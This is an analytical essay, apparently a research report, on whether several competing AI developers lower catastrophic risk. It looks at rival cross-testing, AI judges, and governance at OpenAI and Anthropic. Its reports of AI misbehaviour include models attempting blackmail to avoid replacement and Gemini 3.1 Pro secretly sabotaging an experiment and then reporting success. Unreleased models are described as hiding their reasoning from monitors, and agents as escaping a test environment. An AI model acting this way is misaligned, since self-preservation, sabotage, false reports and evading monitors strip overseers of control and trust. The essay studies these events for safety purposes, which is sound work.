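A wrong answer on a test requires only the model to fail, but a catastrophe would usually require several failures: the model behaves dangerously or helps someone who intends harm, the developer's monitoring misses it, and nobody stops it in time. Even if two developers' models shared every wrong answer on a law exam, the companies could have different security teams, release rules and customers.

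Suppose two models behave dangerously in the same 10% of situations, and each developer's safeguards independently miss 10% of the dangerous behaviour. Each developer then fails in 1% of situations, and both fail in 0.1%. If the models' dangerous behaviour were also independent, both would fail in only 0.01%. Independent safeguards can therefore preserve much of the value of a second developer even when the models have the same flaws.

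The actual overlap could also be worse than the measured overlap. Researchers can mark an answer wrong only if they know the right one, so tests miss any mistake that the models share with the people who wrote the test. Developers may also react the same way to an event. For example, a rival's release might lead them all to shorten their testing in the same month, and comparing the finished models would not reveal this.

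How much the overlap matters depends on how many developers have to avoid the failure. In Knight and Leveson's million tests, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same test. In the Colombian study, only five of the 305 questions were missed by all 15 models. A group that needs a majority to be right can therefore be much less reliable than it would be if its members failed independently, and still rarely have all of them fail at once. That helps customers who need only one working AI service, provided they can tell which one is working.

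Testing cannot establish that very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also found the arguments for assuming independence too weak.

If two AI developers each have a 2% chance of failing per year, ten years without a joint failure would be very likely whether their risks were independent (99.6%) or half shared (90%). Waiting for catastrophes would therefore be a slow and harmful way to estimate β, the shared fraction of risk. Near misses are more common, and investigators could learn more by checking whether the fault behind each one also exists at other developers.

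## Whether a rival developer notices the error

A second developer might also prevent some failures by noticing the first one's mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the leading Western AI developers, gives this as a reason to keep them separate. Competitors have the expertise to recognise malpractice and an incentive to expose it. A merged project could more easily give its models a secret loyalty, meaning hidden behaviour that serves one person or group, because few outsiders would know how to find it. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

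### What a rival needs

To catch an error, a rival needs enough skill and computing power to recognise it, access to the faulty system, a reason to look, a way to be heard, and time to act before it does harm. An outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a non-profit testing group, needs the same five things but has different strengths.

| Condition | Rival developer | Outside evaluator |
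|---|---|---|
| Skill and compute | Has trained similar models and has plenty of chips | Skilled at testing, but usually with far less compute |
| Access | Usually the same as a paying customer's | Sometimes includes unreleased models and internal documents |
| A reason to look | Gains if a competitor's product looks unsafe | Testing is its job |
| A way to be heard | Can publish, but people may suspect a commercial motive | More credible, but the developer may restrict what it publishes |
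| Time | Can normally start only after release | Can start earlier if the developer agrees |

The rival's main advantage is skill, because a company that has spent months stopping its own models from cheating knows what cheating looks like. But the same background can leave it with the other developer's blind spots, and an evaluator trained in another field may question something that both developers take for granted.

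Evaluators sometimes see things that no competitor would. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Anthropic let METR read the passages it had removed from the public version of its report on the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). But the developer decides whether such access continues. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

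A rival usually has to use the product like any other customer, and the seller can make even that difficult. Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. A competitor that ran safety tests on worsened answers could have drawn the wrong conclusions.

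A rival's commercial motive also leads it to look for faults that embarrass a competitor, which are not always the dangerous ones. It may keep quiet about a fault if its own models have the same one, or if it expects the competitor to retaliate. Companies do cooperate when it benefits them all. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three firms were sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

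Neither rivals nor independent evaluators can normally force a developer to act, and evaluators may not be free to publish their findings. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relays a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what independent evaluators published, and that OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information. A rival that tests a public product without a contract is freer to publish.

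### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the tests.

The results below come from OpenAI (2025) and from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's half.

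| Tester | What it tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Obeying the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini, partly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Answering hard factual questions | Claude models declined up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less but made up more answers |
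| OpenAI | Scheming, or secretly working against instructions | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse |
| Anthropic | Helping users who intend harm | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with requests about drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks; o3 and the Claude models resisted much more |
| Anthropic | Flattering users | All the models did it at times, and some endorsed users' delusions, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
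| Anthropic | Avoiding replacement | All the models would attempt blackmail given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive |

The exchange produced little evidence that either company had missed a serious fault in its own models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results on o3 matched its own internal findings, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally fell within OpenAI's existing research priorities. Anthropic tested some situations that OpenAI had not, including conversations about spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing. OpenAI valued these tests as extra confirmation but named no serious fault that it first learned about from Anthropic.

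A company has an incentive to say it already knew about its flaws. Even if it did know, it may not have fixed them. The three OpenAI models that helped with dangerous requests were in use in ChatGPT at the time. A competitor's published results can add pressure to fix a problem the developer has been tolerating.

Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of the measures, so the tests also seem to have been more than an attempt to make a competitor look bad.

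Rivals can raise false alarms too. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which often failed to recognise a polite or partial refusal. Most of Anthropic's tests used a format that did not suit OpenAI's models, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models look worse than they were.

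The exchange came too late to prevent harm when the models were first released. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that it also left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests, and an Anthropic safety researcher said he wanted to keep giving OpenAI's safety staff access.

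OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement for stress-testing each other's models in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the proposed contract was legally binding and barred each company from keeping the other's data. It covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

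### Faults that came to light in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case of one developer exposing another's fault. The team, which included staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, tested models from six developers in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, managers at an AI company had overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment on another model.

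Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when a manager asked directly. The other 11 models secretly interfered in one of their 220 runs, although many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

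Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might misbehave in a scenario tailored to those models instead. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret interference could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The study still shows that a competitor's researchers can find a serious fault in a released model and publish enough detail for others to check it.

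No rival developer discovered the most serious known fault of that summer, the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself reported the break-in before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. But OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found Claude's three hacks. The earliest dated from April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

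OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, while Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Although the faults differed, one company's accident gave the other a reason to look for faults of its own. A company can learn this way without access to a competitor's model, but only if the competitor notices its mistake and admits it.

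### Models that rivals cannot test

Rivals may know least about the most powerful models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

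Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment.

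A model can do harm before it is released. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the activity in the July break-in, and a developer may use an internal model to write code and tests for its successors. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two researchers who say developers have often failed to deploy safeguards on models they use internally.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from some misuse, but competitors, customers and academic researchers lose the chance to find its faults. Konwinski describes safety as "error correction" and argues that more of the best researchers should be able to work on frontier models without joining one of a few private companies. He proposes a publicly supported research centre, which would increase the number of people checking models but could also add another frontier developer.

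Rivals can sometimes tell that a powerful internal model exists. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published mathematical proofs found with unreleased models. But a correct proof is poor evidence of whether a model follows instructions or tries to escape its test environment. A rival with an equally advanced model might find the same type of fault in its own system and warn the others. Otherwise, outsiders can check an internal model only if the developer gives them access.

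### How good the checking has to be

An additional developer can make its own mistakes, but it may also catch a rival's. A simple calculation shows how good the checking must be to outweigh the extra mistakes.

Suppose a lone developer that nobody checks has a small probability p of causing a catastrophe. As before, βp comes from causes that would be common to all developers, and (1 − β)p comes from its own mistakes. With n developers, there are n chances of an unshared mistake. Each mistake does harm only if all n − 1 rivals fail to catch it in time. If each rival independently catches a share q of such mistakes, the chance that they all miss one is (1 − q)^(n−1). When p is small, the separate risks nearly add up, so the total is approximately:

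βp + n(1 − β)p(1 − q)^(n−1)

The lone developer's risk is βp + (1 − β)p. The shared part, βp, appears in both totals because a common cause counts once however many developers there are, and rivals with the same blind spot do not catch it. It therefore cancels out of the comparison. Dividing what remains by (1 − β)p shows that n developers are safer than one when:

n(1 − q)^(n−1) < 1

This is equivalent to q > 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)). The calculation assumes that every developer has the same small p, that any one failure is enough to cause the harm, and that competition does not change p. The last column below replaces independent checking with the opposite extreme, in which every rival catches exactly the same mistakes, so the condition becomes n(1 − q) < 1.

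| Number of developers | Minimum q if rivals check independently | Minimum q if all rivals catch the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 23% | 90% |

If rivals check independently, the minimum chance of noticing an error (q) that each needs for the group to be less risky than a single developer falls as developers are added. A second developer can therefore increase the risk even when a larger group would reduce it. At q = 40%, the risk from unshared mistakes is 20% higher with two developers than with one, 8% higher with three and 14% lower with four. If the rivals all run similar tests and miss the same things, the minimum q rises with each new developer.

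Shared errors do not affect the break-even point, but they limit how much checking can reduce the risk. With p at 2% and half of it shared, two developers that never check each other have a risk of about 3%. If each catches 80% of the other's unshared mistakes, the risk falls to 1.4%, and even perfect checking could not bring it below 1%.

Nobody has measured q. It can't be calculated from the 2025 exchange or the study by Lynch and colleagues, because nobody knows how many faults the testers missed. The five conditions suggest that a q of 50% would be hard to reach. If the conditions are independent and equally likely to hold, each must hold 87% of the time for a rival to catch half of the mistakes.

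Unreleased models make the requirement even harder to meet because rivals have no access to them. If half of all unshared mistakes do their damage before release, two developers would be only as safe as one, even if rivals caught every mistake in released models. Five developers cannot be as safe as one if more than a fifth of unshared mistakes do their damage before release.

The comparison also changes if the lone developer has an outside evaluator. If the evaluator would catch half of the developer's unshared mistakes, two developers without evaluators would each have to catch more than 75% of the other's mistakes to be safer than the lone developer. If the evaluator worked equally well at both rivals, and independently of their checks on each other, the threshold would return to 50%.

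### When AI models do the checking

Developers increasingly use AI models to test other AI models, because people cannot read thousands of long conversations. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results in the 2025 exchange, and Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify their runs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models similar to themselves. They compared how often two models agreed with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

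(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the two models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive score means they agree more often. The score corrects for accuracy because highly accurate models agree on most questions even if they are independent.

Nine judge models then marked 39 models' answers to thousands of exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

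In one example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a larger Llama model, made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

If a developer uses one of its own models to grade another, the grading is likely to be lenient. A less similar model from a competitor should be a better judge, which is one argument for having rivals. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so this advantage may shrink.

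The bias does not decide every result, since Anthropic rated o3 above Claude Opus 4 despite using Claude for much of the scoring. The judges that Goel and colleagues tested were much weaker than current models, and marking an exam differs from spotting dangerous behaviour. A developer can limit the problem by having people read a sample of the results, as OpenAI did when it found its grader's mistakes.

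### Whether extra checks can backfire

The break-even calculation assumes that nobody becomes less careful because somebody else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this kind of assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. Each extra guard might be an insider who helps a thief. Guards may do less when they expect others to step in. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

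New safeguards can also fail in new ways. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

A developer might shorten its own tests because it expects competitors to find whatever it misses. If it gives a competitor special access to a model with fewer safeguards, thieves have another way to steal the model, and more people could leak what they learn about it.

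These effects could easily outweigh the benefit. If two developers each catch 60% of the other's unshared mistakes, their combined risk from such mistakes is 80% of a lone developer's. That advantage disappears if the extra protection leads each to make 25% more mistakes. A larger group could fare worse. If five developers each catch 60% of a rival's unshared mistakes, their combined risk from those mistakes is about an eighth of a lone developer's. But if each relies on the others to check and catches only 20%, the combined risk rises to about twice a lone developer's.

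Nobody has shown that AI developers check their own models less carefully when they expect a rival to check them too. The 2025 exchange covered only a few models, all already released, so it gave neither company much reason to do so. Developers could reduce the danger by deciding in advance who must check what. Unannounced tests would also help, because a company that doesn't know whether a rival is testing its models has less reason to rely on that rival.

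## When a board and a chief executive collide

A developer's board can, at least formally, make the company fix a dangerous fault, because it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A rival that finds the fault usually has no such power. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

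### From the dismissal to the return

OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board also governed the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting.

Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023, and six remained. Two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All four signed the document dismissing Altman, according to The Verge Today (2026).

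| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 | The four directors signed the dismissal and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive |
| 17 | The board announced its decision and removed Brockman as chairman; he and three senior researchers resigned |
| 18 | Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new company to employ people leaving OpenAI |
| 19 | Talks on Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch |
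| 20 | Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman; 745 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned |
| 21 | The board agreed to rehire Altman and make way for new directors |

Murati's position shows how quickly support for the dismissal collapsed. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. In later testimony, she still accused him of setting executives against each other, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. But she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

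About 97% of employees signed the letter, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Employees did not always sign out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, an employee at the time, later told a jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety.

### Conflicting accounts of the reasons

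In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for dismissing Altman: he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples.

More detail came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accuses the company of betraying its charitable mission. In an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with him.

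When the case reached trial in 2026, Toner also described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, not a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release only after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

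Sutskever's memo rested on thin evidence. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with several of the people they concerned. In one section, he alleged that Altman had lied about an internal safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Under oath, Sutskever said that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

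Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal for his return. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but no full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or finances.

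The court testimony complicates that conclusion. Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) lists safety protocols among the directors' reasons. The accounts are compatible if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind but doubted what Altman told them about safety procedures. Part-time directors get most of their information from management, so a board that distrusts its chief executive can't oversee safety well.

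None of these accounts is disinterested. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. The two directors who oversaw WilmerHale's review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back.

### Why legal authority was not enough

The directors controlled a legal entity, but its value depended on staff, money and computing power, and all three could leave together.

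Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. Microsoft had built the supercomputer that OpenAI used and had rights to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work. If everyone who signed the letter had gone, about 25 people would have remained at OpenAI.

The threat to resign also became stronger as more people joined it, much as a bank run does. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a job and changes little, but once nearly everyone plans to resign, staying means working for a company with almost no colleagues and perhaps no investors. Investors had a similar problem, because a planned sale of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion was at risk. The belief that everyone else would follow Altman was a common cause of failure for staff, capital and compute, which had looked like separate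 supports for the company.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us", Luciano-Adams reported. It made the staff's threats more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Musk alleges that Microsoft helped engineer a takeover of the board. Nadella said he acted because he wanted to stop the staff from scattering and could not get a straight answer from the directors about what Altman had done.

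According to GeekWire, Nadella also opposed two possible new directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Taylor, who became chairman, pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors.

The directors kept their legal powers to the end and used them to reverse their own decision. Altman later called this a kind of governance failure. He said the board could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work" (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

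A less structural explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not warned important partners or let Altman respond. The board had not expected its decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience, and he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and they might have kept her support if they had been able to give one.

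Preparing better would also have been risky. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Each extra interview or early call to Microsoft would have made Altman more likely to find out. The crisis shows that a chief executive whom staff and investors are ready to follow is hard to investigate as well as hard to remove, though a single case can't show whether a careful board would have won.

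### What competitors changed

Competing AI companies made the staff's threat to leave stronger. Nadella testified that he had worried Altman and Brockman might start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. A board can rely less on its staff to stay when more employers want to hire them.

A competitor also gave the board another option. Over that weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Accounts of the talks differ:

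- Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. He recalled a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei on the Saturday or Sunday, at which Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter.
- Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reported during the crisis that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, hoping to persuade him to replace Altman.
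- Toner disputed Sutskever's account, according to Marketing AI Institute. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* reports her testimony that a merger was one of several difficult options at a time when OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign.

The talks ended quickly. If they had succeeded, a governance crisis at one developer would have put two leading developers under one chief executive. Even when there are several developers, they can therefore lose some of their independence from each other just when one of them is in trouble.

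Customers also had reasons to consider other suppliers. Nadella said he had tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. Microsoft was a partial backup because it already sold OpenAI's models through its cloud and had rights to the technology. Customers who wanted a different developer could turn to Anthropic or Google, although OpenAI's GPT-4 was then ahead of both companies' models.

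### The same five days with no comparable developer

If OpenAI had been the only company able to build models of that quality, its employees could still have gone to Microsoft, which made the most important offer and itself depended on OpenAI for its best models. A company with enough money and chips can become a developer by hiring an existing developer's staff. But fewer companies would have been competing to hire OpenAI's employees, so they would have had less leverage, and the board might have held out longer.

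Holding out would also have done the public more harm. During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think they applied.

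Toner's position is much harder to defend if hospitals, governments and software companies all depend on a single developer than if other careful developers remain or a pause in frontier AI would make the world safer. The directors of a sole developer might never dare to use their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, because the company could collapse and harm everyone who relied on it.

A leadership crisis can also coincide with a technical one. If a developer needs an urgent safety decision from its chief executive ten times a year, at random moments, the chance that at least one falls within a given five-day period is about 13%. OpenAI's chief executive changed from Altman to Murati to Shear in three days. During a week like that, an employee with an alarming test result might not know whom to tell.

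A second developer could keep serving customers during such a week and might lend experts, but someone inside the first company would still need clear authority to shut down a dangerous model.

### What replaced the old structure

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of it, and Microsoft held 27%. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

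A 26% stake would not normally give anyone control. The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares that lets its board appoint the company's directors and remove them. The state of California supervises charities that operate there, and its attorney general agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones for safety are these:

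| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
| The committee's chair | The chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and gets the information its directors get |
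| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the foundation's board |
| Changes of control or mission | The foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting |

The notice period gives California time to go to court, but the agreement contains no automatic veto. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions, including that two directors sit only on the foundation's board.

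The committee's power to halt a release fills a gap that the 2023 crisis exposed. The old board's strongest response to a chief executive it distrusted was to dismiss him, which put the whole company at risk. Halting one release is a much smaller step, and employees are less likely to resign over a delayed model than over a dismissed founder. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

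The committee has used this power. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. He said nobody had pushed back. That is encouraging, but it also means the committee has not yet had to enforce a decision against a chief executive who refuses to comply, and Altman or his delegate normally approves releases.

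A power to stop releases was of little use against the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. The agreement also covers the company's safety practices during model development, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets this. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff to check what managers tell it. Without such staff, the committee would have much the same problem as the 2023 board, which relied on management's account.

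Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board. In July 2026, as OpenAI considered a stock market listing, it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain objected that their banks are prominent OpenAI customers. Their experience may help with finances, but it does little to make the foundation's judgment independent of the company's.

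In September, OpenAI's foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, and his appointment gave the foundation its second separate director before the one-year deadline. Christiano wrote that rapid progress carried a considerable risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable.

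Two separate directors can ask awkward questions, but they can't outvote the rest. Nonprofit law specialist Ellen Aprill said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. She added that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### A single point of failure or a company that survived

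On one reading, November 2023 exposed a dangerous single point of failure at OpenAI. The board, which was legally responsible for the organisation's mission, decided that it could not trust the chief executive but was unable to replace him. An organisation that depends so heavily on one person might also be unable to remove a leader who was about to release a dangerous model.

On the other reading, OpenAI proved resilient. It kept operating through three changes of chief executive, the threatened exodus never happened, and the planned share sale went ahead. The new board set up a whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. By the time of the Musk trial, investors valued the company at $852 billion.

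The evidence for resilience mostly concerns the business. ChatGPT and Microsoft's OpenAI services kept working for the customers who relied on them. But OpenAI regained stability only because the directors backed down, so its survival is poor evidence that anyone could overrule its chief executive. It is also limited evidence of how the company would cope with a longer crisis, because the staff had threatened to leave but had not yet done so.

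The severity of the oversight failure depends on whether the directors were right about Altman. If they were, employees and investors overrode a justified warning, and the company survived with the problem still in place. If they were wrong, employees and investors corrected a serious mistake by an inexperienced board, and their ability to leave acted as a check on the board. WilmerHale found that the directors could dismiss Altman but did not have to, which is consistent with either possibility.

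But the power to leave is an unreliable check on safety. Employees and investors are likely to use it when a decision threatens their work or their money, so they may be more likely to leave if the company halts a profitable model than if it releases one too early. The foundation could still replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI's staff could still respond by leaving. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, whose licence to its technology is no longer exclusive. But it has promised investors far more growth, and a board that stopped a major model would have to persuade both investors and staff to stay.

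## When safety depends on a few people's judgment

Investors usually use "key-person risk" to mean that a company could lose money if an important person died or left, and some companies buy insurance against it. At a frontier AI developer, a leader can also endanger the public while still in the job.

### Loss, error and pressure

When a leader leaves suddenly, a company can lose knowledge, staff and clear authority at once, as OpenAI nearly did in November 2023. A trained successor and written procedures reduce this risk.

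A successor is no help if the leader stays and makes a bad decision, and even a careful leader can make one. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Whether it is wise for Anthropic to build frontier models despite that risk depends on his judgments about rivals, timing and safety research. If one of those judgments is badly wrong, careful engineering at Anthropic may not make up for it, and someone would need the power to overrule him.

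Other people can also put pressure on a leader. A government can threaten to cancel contracts, investors can threaten to sell their shares, and employees can threaten to resign. When only a few people make a decision, anyone trying to change it has fewer people to persuade or frighten.

Protecting a founder from investor pressure can also make the founder's bad decisions harder to stop. If investors cannot remove a founder, they cannot force the founder to release a dangerous model or prevent the founder from releasing one.

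### Anthropic's seven founders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a division of control between the company's founders and a trust.

Seven Anthropic co-founders own the Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the rest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets its trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. Amodei holds one of these, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, holds another.

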